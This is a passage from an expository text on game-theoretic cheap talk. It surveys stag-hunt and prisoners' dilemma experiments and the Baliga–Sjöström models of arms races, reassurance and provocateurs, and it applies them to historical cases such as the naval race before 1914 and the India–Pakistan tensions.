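| Both cooperated, two-way messages | 70% | 18.5% |
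| Only one cooperated, no messages | 30% | 27% |
| Only one cooperated, two-way messages | 13.5% | 47% |
| Agreements to cooperate that both kept | 93% | 25% |

People promised to cooperate more than 80 per cent of the time in both versions, but in Aumann's they usually broke the agreement. Messages did raise cooperation there, though much of the increase came from people who cooperated when the other player did not, and so got nothing. These figures imply that messages raised the average payoff from 684 to 886 points in the neutral version and lowered it slightly in Aumann's, from 649 to 638.

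Conflicting announcements explain little of this. In Aumann's version, only 26 per cent of the people who broke a promise to cooperate had just seen their partner announce defection, compared with 75 per cent in the neutral version.

Coordination should have been easiest in the self-signalling version, where a promise to cooperate is credible, but only about half of the announcements were such promises. When both players promised to cooperate, both kept their word 18 times out of 25. But most pairs did not exchange promises, and play settled on joint defection. Clark and colleagues think that the 900 points for joint defection were too close to 1,000 to make attempting cooperation worthwhile. They calculate that, given how people responded to messages, promising to cooperate would have been worthwhile only if joint defection had earned less than about 850 points.

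### Where the experiments disagree

Charness got a very different result with Aumann's kind of stag hunt. In some groups of his 252 participants in Barcelona, players earned 90 points each if both cooperated and 70 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by choosing one of two actions to complete the sentence "I intend to play" on a form.

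Both players cooperated 16 per cent of the time without messages and 86 per cent of the time with them. When there were messages, the rate hardly varied with how much a player stood to lose by cooperating alone. Speakers promised to cooperate 95 per cent of the time and kept 94 per cent of those promises.

Charness then tested Aumann's version with Clark and colleagues' payoffs and one-way messages, and both players cooperated 84 per cent of the time instead of 18.5 per cent. When he ran the neutral version, both players cooperated in 86 per cent of pairs after a promise to cooperate, almost the same as in Aumann's version. The temptation that Aumann identified therefore made no visible difference when only one player could send a message.

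To explain the gap, Charness suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may trust handwriting more than a computer message, and that students in Barcelona may have expected more of each other than students in Manchester did. One-way talk doesn't always work so well. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2010) describes a study by Burton, Loomes and Sefton in which both players cooperated 52 per cent of the time with one-way messages and 34 per cent with two-way. In another, by Duffy and Feltovich, one-way messages raised joint cooperation from 61 to 84 per cent. Agranov's survey, *Communication in Games*, concludes that one-way messages are highly effective in stag hunts with equal payoffs, while results for two-way messages vary more. It also finds that talk has much less effect when only one player gains from moving to the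 efficient equilibrium.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. He had speakers record their action before writing their message, and told listeners about this order. Speakers still promised to cooperate 82 per cent of the time, but both players cooperated in only 38 per cent of pairs. Some groups cooperated almost throughout, and others stopped within a few rounds. On the strictest statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from play without messages.

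So Aumann was wrong if he meant that such a promise can never change what people do. His reasoning seems to describe behaviour better when the listener knows that the speaker had decided what to do before speaking. Governments often announce a policy after settling it internally, and a rival who suspects this has less reason to treat the announcement as an invitation to coordinate.

### Players who reason only a few steps

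Ellingsen and Östling explain how promises can work in Aumann's game by dropping the assumption that everyone reasons perfectly about everyone else. Their model starts with an imaginary player who picks an action at random and announces it truthfully. A one-step player believes everyone else behaves this way, a two-step player believes everyone else is a one-step player, and so on. Players in the model tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying.

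Without messages, a one-step hunter thinks the other hunter is equally likely to hunt stag or rabbits. She would then get 4.5 on average from hunting stag and 7.5 from hunting rabbits, so she hunts rabbits. A two-step hunter expects this and hunts rabbits too, as does everyone who reasons further.

If one hunter can speak first, a one-step listener believes what she hears and hunts the same animal. A two-step speaker expects to be believed, so she promises to hunt stag and keeps her word, which gets her 9. A two-step listener expects the speaker to be a one-step player, who would hunt rabbits and say so. If the listener hears "stag", she concludes that it came from the imaginary truthful player, and she hunts stag. Two hunters who each reason at least two steps therefore catch the stag, although the listener misunderstands why the speaker was honest.

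When both hunters speak, one-step hunters announce an action at random and then do whatever the other hunter announced, so when two of them meet, they hunt different animals half the time. More sophisticated hunters promise to hunt stag and do so. In Aumann's game, two-way talk gives a higher average payoff than one-way talk as long as one-step hunters make up less than two-thirds of the population.

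Ellingsen and Östling also use the model to explain why reassurance can be useful even when it should be unnecessary. In one of their games, the first player can take a guaranteed payoff of 10 or try for 11, which she gets only if the second player cooperates. If he doesn't, she gets 0. The second player always does better by cooperating, so in standard theory the first player can count on his cooperation without a promise. In practice, she may doubt that he has understood the game, and hearing him say "I will cooperate" can reassure her.

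The model depends on players' slight preference for honesty, without which messages would have no effect. Demichelis and Weibull put a similarly tiny aversion to lying into an evolutionary model and found that only the efficient outcome was stable. Heller, in *Language, meaning, and games*, showed that this result comes from a discontinuity in the preferences they assumed and would not follow from a small aversion to lying alone.

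The few-steps model also does not explain well when promises fail. In all three of Clark and colleagues' games, a one-step player without messages expects 800 points from defecting and 500 from cooperating. The model therefore predicts the same behaviour in all three games, but the subjects' behaviour differed greatly between them. This may be partly because the model describes people meeting a game for the first time, while the subjects had ten rounds to learn whom to trust. Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018), in *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, avoided that problem by having people play each of eight games only once. People used messages both to coordinate and to deceive. Few-steps models and standard equilibrium theory together explained many of the patterns, but the behaviour of the more sophisticated speakers was hard to explain.

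### Promises in the prisoners' dilemma

In a one-shot prisoners' dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither self-signalling nor self-committing. The speaker wants the listener to cooperate whatever she plans to do herself, and she does better by defecting even if he believes her.

Charness included a prisoners' dilemma to check whether people were simply reluctant to go back on what they had written. Each player earned 90 points if both cooperated and 70 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator 10. Speakers promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time but kept only about one in ten of those promises. Listeners cooperated just as rarely, and both players cooperated in 2 of 90 pairs. A speaker who broke a promise that the other player trusted gained 30 points, worth about 20 US cents.

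Yet talk often does produce cooperation when people can say more than this. Agranov reports broad agreement that it does so in prisoners' dilemmas and similar games with more players, citing meta-analyses by David Sally (1995) and Daniel Balliet (2010). Bare statements of intent have little or no effect, free-form written messages have more, and face-to-face conversation has the most. In one comparison, video conferences worked as well as meeting in person, while audio alone did significantly worse.

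Agranov suggests that talk makes people less uncertain about what others will do and draws their attention to norms of cooperation. Reducing uncertainty can't be enough in a true prisoners' dilemma, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. Balliet also found that talk has a stronger effect in larger groups, although larger groups should find it harder to settle what everyone will do.

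Farrell and Rabin's explanation is that the stated payoffs leave out some of what people care about. Guilt could be one example. In Susan and Roberto's joint project, slacking while the other worked hard earned 8 points. Suppose both promise to work hard, and anyone who slacks while the other works loses *g* points to guilt, leaving 8 − *g*.

If *g* is more than 1, exploiting a hard worker is worth less than the 7 points from both working hard, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Each player then wants to work hard if the chance that the other will is above 1/*g*. If *g* is more than 2, exploiting a hard worker is worth less than the 6 points from slacking together. A player who plans to slack would then prefer the other to slack too, so the promise becomes self-signalling. A strong enough sense of guilt can therefore make a worthless promise fully credible, if each player knows the other feels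 it.

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg looked for this kind of guilt in an experiment published in 2006. Player A could enter a partnership with player B or stay out. If A entered, B chose between a selfish action and one that would probably benefit A. A could get a low payoff even if B chose the second action, so a low payoff didn't prove that B had broken a promise. Free-form messages from B made A somewhat more willing to enter. Charness and Dufwenberg argued that people dislike falling short of what others expect of them, and that a promise raises those expectations. People may also dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects.

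A later experiment replaced free messages with a fixed one in which B promised to choose the cooperative action. Agranov reports that the fixed message did not have the same effect on A's willingness to enter. People seem to respond more to a message the sender has written for them, perhaps because it is better evidence of how the sender feels.

### Do governments feel bound by their promises?

These experiments are weak evidence about promises between governments. In the laboratory, the person who makes the promise also decides whether to keep it and would feel any guilt about breaking it. In a government, one official may draft the promise, another may deliver it and a third may decide years later whether to honour it. A leader who does feel bound by the promise may still believe that the duty to protect the country comes first. The gain from breaking a promise is also likely to be far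 larger than the 20 cents at stake in the laboratory.

The form of most official statements is also discouraging, because a communiqué negotiated line by line resembles the fixed promise more than the free-form message. A private conversation between leaders is closer to the kind of talk that works best in the laboratory, and leaders may well form personal obligations to each other. But those obligations would bind a government only while the leader was in office, and only as far as the leader controlled its policy.

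Talk can also be less effective when the players differ. In an experiment by Chan and colleagues, which Agranov describes, face-to-face talk increased contributions to a shared project when group members differed either in their resources or in how much they benefited from the project, but not when they differed in both. Rival states usually differ in both. Groups drawing on a common resource did better in a study by Hackett and colleagues, where seven of eight came close to the best collective outcome after talking face to face, despite unequal endowments.

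Governments may have other reasons to keep their word, such as protecting a reputation, but then the promise is no longer entirely cheap talk. Without such reasons, it is safer to assume that a government's promise works only where it would also work between players who feel no guilt. This includes coordination games such as the stag hunt but largely excludes the one-shot prisoners' dilemma.

### Announcements by a third party

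An outsider can also help players coordinate. The two firms choosing a technical standard could never average more than 1 by announcing their own plans at the same time. Suppose instead that a standards body tosses a coin and announces the winner. If each firm expects the other to comply, the losing firm gets 1 by complying and nothing by refusing, so both comply. Before the toss, each firm can expect an average payoff of 2, even though the standards body can't enforce its decision.

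Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio that tested this kind of announcement. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they received a public, non-binding suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When the suggestion was efficient and treated them equally, they coordinated 98 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without a suggestion. The rate was 17 to 25 per cent when the suggested equilibrium was inefficient, and 16 per cent when it was unfair. Players didn't always follow the suggestion, and a bad one seems to have made coordination less likely than no suggestion at all.

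The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that law works partly this way. Two drivers can see from a give-way sign which of them should stop. Once each expects the other to obey it, neither wants to ignore it and risk a crash, even if no police are watching. McAdams and Janice Nadler tested the idea with a game in which each player wanted the other to back down but both did worst if neither did. Announcing one of the equilibria moved players towards it, even when a spinner had chosen which one.

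A third party that recommends hunting stag also avoids part of Aumann's objection, since it has no plan of its own to hunt rabbits. Its recommendation gives each hunter a reason to expect the other to hunt stag. But it can't make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoners' dilemma. It also gives Calliope no evidence about Artemis herself, which is a serious limitation if Calliope fears that Artemis would rather exploit her than share the stag.

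## When talk can stop an arms race driven by fear

Calliope may have this fear even if hunters who would exploit her are very rare. She may also suspect that Artemis has the same fear about her and will hunt rabbits to be safe. States face a version of this problem that political scientists call the *security dilemma*. When one country buys weapons for its own defence, its neighbours feel less safe and buy weapons too, even if every country would have preferred that nobody did.

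Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that a tiny chance of facing an aggressor can make an arms race certain between two peaceful governments, and that costless messages can sometimes prevent it.

### How a small fear spreads

Two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
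|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −*c* | *µ* − *c* |
| **Do not build** | −*d* | 0 |

The loss from being caught unarmed is *d*, the gain from being the only one armed is *µ*, and the cost of building is *c*. Both governments know *d* and *µ*, but each knows only its own *c*, which is its type. The cost includes moral and political objections as well as money, so a leader who enjoys the prestige of a new weapon has a low *c*. The two costs are independent, so a government can't learn anything about its rival's cost from its own.

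Every possible *c* is below *d*, so any government would build if it were sure its rival would. If it were sure its rival would not build, it would build only if *c* were below *µ*. A government with *c* below *µ* is a committed armer, because it builds whatever its rival does. Two governments that both have *c* above *µ* are in a stag hunt, but neither can be sure of this.

Suppose *d* is 1, *µ* is 0.05, and *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.9. Both governments will build, even though only 5.6 per cent of governments (0.05/0.9) are committed armers and there is an 89 per cent chance that neither of the two is one.

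To see why, take a government that thinks its rival will build with probability *p*. It expects (1 − *p*)*µ* − *c* from building and −*pd* from not building, so it builds if

*c* < (1 − *p*)*µ* + *pd*

If only committed armers built, *p* would be 5.6 per cent and the right-hand side would be 0.103. Governments with costs between 0.05 and 0.103 would therefore build as a precaution, which brings the share that builds to 11.4 per cent. But every government can work this out. With *p* at 11.4 per cent, the cutoff rises to 0.158, so another group of governments builds out of fear, and so on.

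| Step in the reasoning | Governments build if their cost is below | Share that builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 24% |
| 8 | 0.49 | 54% |
| 12 | 0.82 | 91% |
| 13 | 0.90 | 100% |

All of this happens in the governments' heads before either of them acts.

Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for fear to spread this far. Their *multiplier condition* is that *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a government's cost is below *c*. The left side is what a government with cost *c* expects to lose by staying unarmed if every government with a lower cost builds, and the right side is what it would pay to build. If the condition holds, fear spreads to governments at every cost, and an arms race is the only equilibrium for any *µ* above zero. The example meets the condition because *F*(*c*)*d*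 is *c*/0.9, which is always more than *c*.

The condition fails if low-cost governments are rare enough. Suppose each government were 95 per cent sure that its rival's cost was at least 0.4. Even if every government with a lower cost built, a government with a cost of 0.4 would lose only 0.05 on average by staying unarmed. Building would cost it about 0.35, after subtracting the expected gain from being the only one armed, so it would not build. This kind of race therefore needs considerable uncertainty about the rival's costs, as well as a few committed armers.

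*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) shows that governments that would never build can also stop the fear from spreading. If costs in the example ran up to 1.2 instead of 0.9, a sixth of governments would rather be caught unarmed than build. The cutoff would then stop rising at 0.24, and only 20 per cent of governments would build.

### Who says what

Now suppose each government sends a public message before it decides whether to build, and both send their messages at the same time. Every type of government wants its rival not to build, whatever it plans to do itself. This suggests that every government will send whichever message sounds most peaceful, and Aumann objected to promises in the stag hunt on the same basis.

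A government that said "hawk" would prompt its rival to arm, so even a government with a low cost of arming would rather say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is still certain if a single cutoff separates the two messages, with governments whose costs are below it saying "hawk" and those above it saying "dove".

In the equilibrium they found instead, the most and least aggressive governments send the same message, and a group in the middle sends a different one. The groups in the example are as follows.

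| Group | Cost of building | Share of governments | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.23 | 26% | "Dove" |
| Fairly tough | 0.23 to 0.35 | 13% | "Hawk" |
| Normal | Above 0.35 | 61% | "Dove" |

What the governments do next depends on the pair of messages:

- If both say "hawk", neither builds.
- If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build.
- If both say "dove", very tough governments build and normal ones do not.

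Two governments that both say "hawk" make peace in this equilibrium, strange as that seems. No committed armer says "hawk", so when both governments say it, they learn that each will hold back if the other does. As with the manager's superlatives in Crawford and Sobel's model, what the word conveys depends on who uses it.

Each group prefers the message it sends, as the next table shows for three governments. A government that says "hawk" builds unless its rival also says "hawk". A government that says "dove" can either build regardless or hold back when its rival also says "dove".

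| Cost of building | Say "hawk" | Say "dove" and hold back | Say "dove" and build | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (very tough) | −0.09 | −0.27 | **−0.07** | −0.10 |
| 0.30 (fairly tough) | **−0.26** | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| 0.60 (normal) | −0.52 | **−0.34** | −0.57 | −0.60 |

The very tough government will build anyway, so it only wants its rival to be unarmed. Saying "dove" achieves this 61 per cent of the time, and saying "hawk" only 13 per cent. The normal government also says "dove", because building is so expensive for it that it would rather accept a 26 per cent risk of being caught unarmed.

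The fairly tough government doesn't want to guess whether its rival will build. Weapons are cheap enough that it won't risk being caught unarmed, but too expensive to be worth building against a rival that would have held back. If it says "hawk", a race becomes more likely, but it knows exactly what its rival will do, so the two never end up with only one side armed.

All the governments want the same response from their rivals, which would normally make their messages uninformative. The messages are informative here because governments differ in how much they would give up to know how their rival will respond.

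When both governments say "dove", each puts the chance that the other is very tough at 30 per cent. Building is then worthwhile only for a government whose cost is below 0.33, which includes every very tough government and no normal one. Without messages, governments with costs between 0.23 and 0.35 would have built out of fear and frightened those with slightly higher costs. With messages, the governments in that range identify themselves by saying "hawk", so when both sides say "dove", fear can't spread through them from the very tough to the normal.

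Only about a fifth of the very tough governments are committed armers. The others would prefer mutual restraint but think relying on it is too risky. A government that talks peace and then arms is therefore not necessarily an aggressor.

Committed armers sometimes exploit normal governments, and Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable. Committed armers will always copy whatever message makes a rival hold back, so in any cheap-talk equilibrium where a race is not certain, they sometimes arm against a peaceful government. Even so, every type of government does better than it would without messages.

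### How rare committed armers must be

Baliga and Sjöström's main theorem is that talk can bring the probability of an arms race as close to zero as one likes if *µ* is small enough. A smaller *µ* makes arming alone less tempting and committed armers rarer. The next table shows how quickly the probability falls as *µ* shrinks in the example.

| *µ* | Committed armers | Neither builds | One builds | Both build |
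|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6% | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 93% | 6% | 1% |

In every row, both governments would certainly build if they couldn't talk. Talk therefore helps a great deal even when 5.6 per cent of governments are committed armers, although at least one government still builds most of the time. The chance that neither builds exceeds four in five only when committed armers are about as rare as one in a thousand. Other distributions of costs would give different figures.

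Verifying one government's cost would do more than talk to prevent an arms race, because the fear spreads only if both governments are uncertain about each other. If everyone could verify that cost, the original example, with no messages, would have an equilibrium with an 84 per cent chance that neither government builds, compared with 39 per cent under cheap talk.

The governments also have to reach the right equilibrium. If they babble, a race is certain. A second equilibrium has the same three groups, but the fairly tough group is much larger. In that equilibrium, as *µ* approaches zero, both governments refrain from building only about half the time.

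Baliga and Sjöström see Britain as a sincere dove in 1912, when it hoped to head off a naval race with Germany. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish line and the race went ahead. They see Hitler as an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed a naval accord that he did not intend to respect. They class Ronald Reagan as a hawk who later reached successful arms control agreements. These cases suggest that leaders have used all three strategies, but they do not test the theory, because Baliga and Sjöström classified the leaders after seeing how they behaved.

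The result applies only if fear of the rival's intentions drives the race. If attacking first brings a large advantage, the governments are probably in a prisoners' dilemma, where talk is useless. Talk also cannot help if the danger comes from warning systems that might report an attack when there is none.

### Doubts about the situation

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three sources of conflict in the security dilemma. *Mistrust* is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, and *misperception* comes from observing its actions imperfectly. *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the rival believes, including what it believes about one's own beliefs. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the source of conflict between the governments is mistrust.

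Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, studied misunderstanding and reached a much gloomier conclusion. In their model, two countries know each other's preferences but are unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence. If it favours attack, they are in a prisoners' dilemma, and if it favours defence, a stag hunt. Each country has a private estimate of the balance, which may be slightly wrong.

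Suppose a positive number means that defence has the advantage, and each country's estimate of it is within 1 of the true value. A country whose estimate is below −1 knows that it is in a prisoners' dilemma, so it defects. Suppose also that the stag hunt has the same payoffs as Artemis and Calliope's, so a country cooperates only if it is at least 7/8 sure that the other will.

Suppose countries with high enough estimates cooperate, and call the lowest such estimate *x*. A country whose estimate is exactly *x* thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be below *x* as above it. A rival with an estimate below *x* will defect, so the chance that the rival cooperates is at most 1/2. This is well below 7/8, so the country at *x* defects, which contradicts the definition of *x*. The same contradiction arises for every value of *x*, so neither country ever cooperates.

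This holds even if both estimates are 100, which means that both countries are certain they are in a stag hunt and certain that the other is certain too. Some doubt always remains further along the chain of what each believes about the other's beliefs, and that doubt is enough for the argument to hold. Acharya and Ramsay regard these layers of belief as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them, not as a literal account of how leaders reason.

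Talk doesn't seem to help much here. Suppose some exchange of messages leads countries to cooperate, and again consider a country with the lowest estimate at which any country cooperates. A rival with a slightly lower estimate will defect, but it still gains if the first country cooperates. It will therefore send whatever message brings that about, and the first country can't tell it from a rival that means to cooperate.

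Acharya and Ramsay turn this argument into a proof that no form of cheap talk helps in a version of the game where estimates move in whole steps. When estimates can take any value, they prove two narrower results. One-way talk fails with any finite number of possible messages. Two-way talk in which each country has two possible messages fails if a country needs to be more than 7/8 sure that the other will cooperate. They leave open whether a richer two-way conversation could succeed.

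Acharya and Ramsay also identify two conditions under which cooperation is possible. If a country will cooperate even when it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to do so, cooperation can be an equilibrium without any talk. If a country that defects would rather its rival defected too, a message from one side can restore cooperation in some cases. The same preference made promises self-signalling in one of Clark and colleagues' stag hunts. But Acharya and Ramsay find it implausible between rival states, since a country that defects would normally prefer its rival to cooperate.

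The two theories differ over what the countries are uncertain about. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government has its own cost of building weapons. Governments with different costs make different trade-offs between a peaceful rival and a predictable one, so the middle group has a reason to reveal itself. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, both countries' incentives depend on the same fact, so no group has a similar reason to reveal itself. The correlation between the countries' estimates of that fact is not enough to explain the difference. Acharya and Ramsay point to an example by Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris in which talk works even though the players' types are correlated.

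Acharya and Ramsay think their model fits the period before the First World War, when states were uncertain about military technology and the advantage of attacking. The Second World War fits models of mistrust better, because Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. If they are right, governments can expect more from talk when they are unsure what a rival wants than when they are unsure which actions a new technology makes rational for everyone.

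### Limits on what each side can do

Governments usually decide how much to arm as well as whether to. In *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Fey, Kim and Rothenberg (2007) first let each side choose any amount, then considered limits on that amount. The effect of those limits depends partly on whether one side's arming makes the other keener to arm (*strategic complements*) or less keen (*strategic substitutes*).

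As an example with complements, suppose each country wants its arsenal to exceed half of its rival's by a margin between 0 and 1 that only it knows. One wants a margin of 0.4 and the other 0.8. If both state their margins truthfully, the first builds 1.07 and the second 1.33, and each gets the margin it wanted.

Neither country would gain by lying. If the first exaggerated its needs, the second would build more, but the first could then build more too and restore its margin. In this model, countries care only about getting the right margin, and larger arsenals cost them nothing. Like Wolitzky's seller, they are honest but would do equally well by lying, so even a small cost of building might tempt them to lie.

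Now suppose there is a cap on how much the first country can build. A cap of 2 or more makes no difference, because neither country would ever want to build more than that. If the cap is 1.8, the second country can reveal its exact margin only when that margin is below 0.4, and has to give the same vague answer for anything higher. If neither country can build more than about 1.67, they can tell each other nothing. A capped country may be unable to make up for extra weapons on the other side, so it is tempted to understate its needs in the hope that its rival will build less.

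When contributions are substitutes, as with two allies' spending on a shared defence, honest talk is difficult because neither can contribute less than zero. An ally that wants very little defence can't cancel out its partner's spending. It would instead claim to want a lot, so that its partner would expect a large contribution and spend less. Fey and colleagues show that talk conveys no information unless, for one of the allies, its partner's contribution matters at least twice as much as its own.

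Governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model have even less freedom, since they can only build or not build, but talk can still work between them. So limits on action don't always prevent useful talk. They do so in Fey and colleagues' model because speakers there are honest only as long as they can adjust to whatever the other side does. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each group of governments strictly prefers sending its own message, except for governments exactly at the cutoffs.

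### Reassurance that costs something

*Reassurance* means convincing a rival that you will not exploit its restraint. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that this generally takes costly steps. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016) describes a 1997 model by Kydd in which states decide whether to arm and whether to attack, and a rival's decision to arm helps them judge whether it is "greedy" or only wants security.

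With only these two types, fear doesn't spread the way Baliga and Sjöström describe. Suppose, to adapt their example, that every security-seeking state has a building cost of 0.6 and every greedy state is a committed armer. A security seeker then holds back unless it thinks its rival is more than 58 per cent likely to build. If greedy states are rarer than that, security seekers can hold back without any reassurance. If they are more common, words alone don't help, because greedy states would give the same assurances and there is no fairly tough group to set itself apart.

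A costly step can still work. A greedy state gains at most 0.05 from being believed, because it will build anyway and only wants its rival to be unarmed. A security seeker saves the whole 0.6 if another security seeker believes it. Suppose each state can take a visible step that costs it 0.1, such as scrapping a weapon. No greedy state would find this worthwhile, but a security seeker would if it thought its rival had more than a one in six chance of doing the same. Reassurance can therefore succeed even when most states are greedy. Acharya and Ramsay report a similar conclusion from Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, which shows that costly gestures can reduce even very high distrust to manageable levels.

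Costly steps can also work better than talk in Baliga and Sjöström's own setting. In the original example, with costs spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, a visible step costing 0.06 would be worthwhile for 93 per cent of governments but for no committed armer. Both sides would then refrain from building 86 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent when they could only talk.

But this assumes that such a step exists and that the rival knows how much the speaker gives up by taking it. A real concession might also leave a peaceful country more exposed to attack, or be easy for an aggressor with weapons to spare. Kydd's argument doesn't really contradict Baliga and Sjöström's. Talk alone can be enough when governments committed to arming are very rare and peaceful ones vary widely in how much they dislike arming, but where aggressors are common, the speaker has to give something up.

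Restraint can also survive without messages or concessions if the game is repeated. In Balsgaard's repeated version of Baliga and Sjöström's game, a state that arms now may set off a race that lasts for years, and the fear of this can outweigh the fear of being left behind. He uses the result to explain why so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons.

An earlier finding was that governments that would never build make a race less likely when the game is played once. In his model, where the game is repeated, a larger share of these governments instead makes cooperation harder to sustain, because an aggressive state worries less that its rival will respond by arming.

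### A laboratory test

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's theory on 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each person played once, for money, with an anonymous partner. The instructions called the two actions X and Y and did not mention weapons.

Players knew their own cost of arming but not their partner's. For 10 per cent of players the cost was 3 points, low enough that they would earn more by arming whatever their partner did. It was 5.1 points for another 40 per cent and high for the remaining half. The loss from being unarmed when the partner armed was 11 points, and the gain from arming alone was 5. Each point was worth 50 pence.

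Khan varied the high cost and whether partners could communicate. In half the sessions the high cost was 9 points, which should have stopped the fear from spreading to everyone. In the other half it was 8, which was meant to satisfy the multiplier condition, so that all types would arm. In half the sessions at each cost, partners could exchange free-form messages for three minutes before choosing. Each of the four treatments had 40 people, or 20 pairs.

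| | No messages: share who armed | Chat: share who armed |
|---|---|---|
| High cost of 9 | 55% (22 of 40) | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| High cost of 8 | 65% (26 of 40) | 7.5% (3 of 40) |

Talk had a very large and statistically significant effect. In the treatment with chat and a high cost of 8, no pair ended with both players armed.

The multiplier condition had no significant effect. Khan suggests that participants may not have reasoned through as many layers of beliefs about beliefs as the theory requires. The payoffs may also have contributed, because a high-cost player who expected all the other types to arm would have gained less than 10 pence, on average, by arming too. Participants therefore had little reason to work through the whole chain of reasoning, even if they could.

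It is also doubtful that talk worked the way Baliga and Sjöström describe. In their model, governments choose between two words, and those committed to arming say "dove" and then build. Khan's participants could write whatever they liked, and free-form chat tends to produce cooperation even in a prisoners' dilemma. Each treatment included four players who would earn more by arming whatever their partner did, yet only three people armed in each treatment with a chat. So at least one of those four must have held back, giving up £1 if their partner also held back and £4 if not.

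## When talk provokes conflict or lulls a rival

In Khan's chat sessions, only the two players could speak. Governments also hear from generals, party leaders and militants, some of whom would welcome a conflict. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström show that such a person can provoke an arms race just by talking, even when everyone knows that he wants conflict.

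### How a provocateur works

Governments A and B face the same decision about building weapons as before, and each knows only its own cost. A third player, the provocateur, lives in country A and knows A's cost but not B's. He wants A to build and B not to. Before the governments decide, he can make a provocative public statement or stay silent.

In the earlier example, governments' costs of building are spread evenly between 0 and 1.2, and a government loses 1 if it is caught unarmed and gains 0.05 if only it is armed. A sixth of governments would never build. Without a provocateur, governments build if their cost is below 0.24, so each has a 20 per cent chance of building, and there is a 64 per cent chance that neither does.

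With a provocateur, there is an equilibrium in which his behaviour depends on A's cost.

| A's cost | Share of cases | Provocateur | What A does | Chance that B builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.54 | 45% | Silent | Builds | 52% |
| 0.54 to 0.84 | 25% | Speaks | Builds | 83% |
| Above 0.84 | 30% | Silent | Does not build | 52% |

If A's cost is low, it will build no matter what he says, and if its cost is high, it won't build. In both cases a provocation would only make B more likely to build, so he stays silent. If A's cost is in between, it builds only if it fears B enough, so he speaks.

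When B hears a provocation, it infers that A is in the middle group and is about to build. B then builds too, unless it is among the sixth of governments that never build. A therefore faces an 83 per cent chance that B will build, so it builds, as B expected. Without the provocateur, every government in the middle group would have held back.

B also learns from silence, as Baliga and Sjöström point out. If A says nothing, B can infer that A is not in the middle group. That alone would raise A's chance of building from 20 to 27 per cent. But the higher chance frightens B and makes it more likely to build, which frightens A in turn. This continues until, after silence, A builds 60 per cent of the time and B 52 per cent.

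Overall, the chance that neither government builds falls from 64 to 14 per cent, and the chance that both do rises from 4 to 44 per cent. Both governments are worse off, whatever their type. Even committed armers in country A lose, because their rival is now more likely to be armed. The provocateur gains only when A's cost is between 0.24 and 0.84, which is half the time. Otherwise, A does what it would have done anyway, and B is more likely to build.

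A pacifist in the same position can't undo this. He wants both governments to hold back, so he would say whatever calms B, regardless of A's cost, and B learns nothing from him. Rai and Shekhar (2025) reach a similar result in *Cheap talk with multiple senders and receivers*, which models an informed, peace-loving agent who can't prevent conflict between two ethnic groups by sending private messages.

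### Why the governments don't ignore him

There is still a babbling equilibrium in which nobody listens to the provocateur. The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that the targets of terrorism can always defeat it by refusing to respond as the terrorists want. But if B expects A to build, B can't gain by holding back alone.

The two governments might try to agree to stay calm together, since the provocation has revealed that A would hold back if B did. Baliga and Sjöström see three obstacles. A may suspect that B is a committed armer trying to trick it. Aumann's objection also applies, because B wants A to hold back whether or not B plans to do the same. And a leader who doesn't respond may look weak, as Jimmy Carter did during the Iranian hostage crisis before he lost the 1980 election. If responding to a provocation makes a leader popular enough, the message is no longer pure cheap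 talk, and under some further conditions the babbling equilibrium disappears and the provocation always works.

Baliga and Sjöström's main historical example is Pakistan. In December 2001, militants attacked the Indian parliament. They say Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, sponsored the attack. President Musharraf had recently sent troops to the Afghan border and tried to suppress militant groups. After India mobilised for war, Musharraf moved those troops to the Indian border. The Mumbai attack of November 2008 came when President Zardari wanted better relations with India.

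On their theory, these attacks were moderately good news about Pakistan's leaders, because the ISI would not have needed to provoke India if those leaders were already determined to fight over Kashmir. If the leaders were more hawkish, the ISI might do better to prepare quietly for a surprise attack, as in the Kargil war of 1999. So an absence of provocations should not do much to reassure India.

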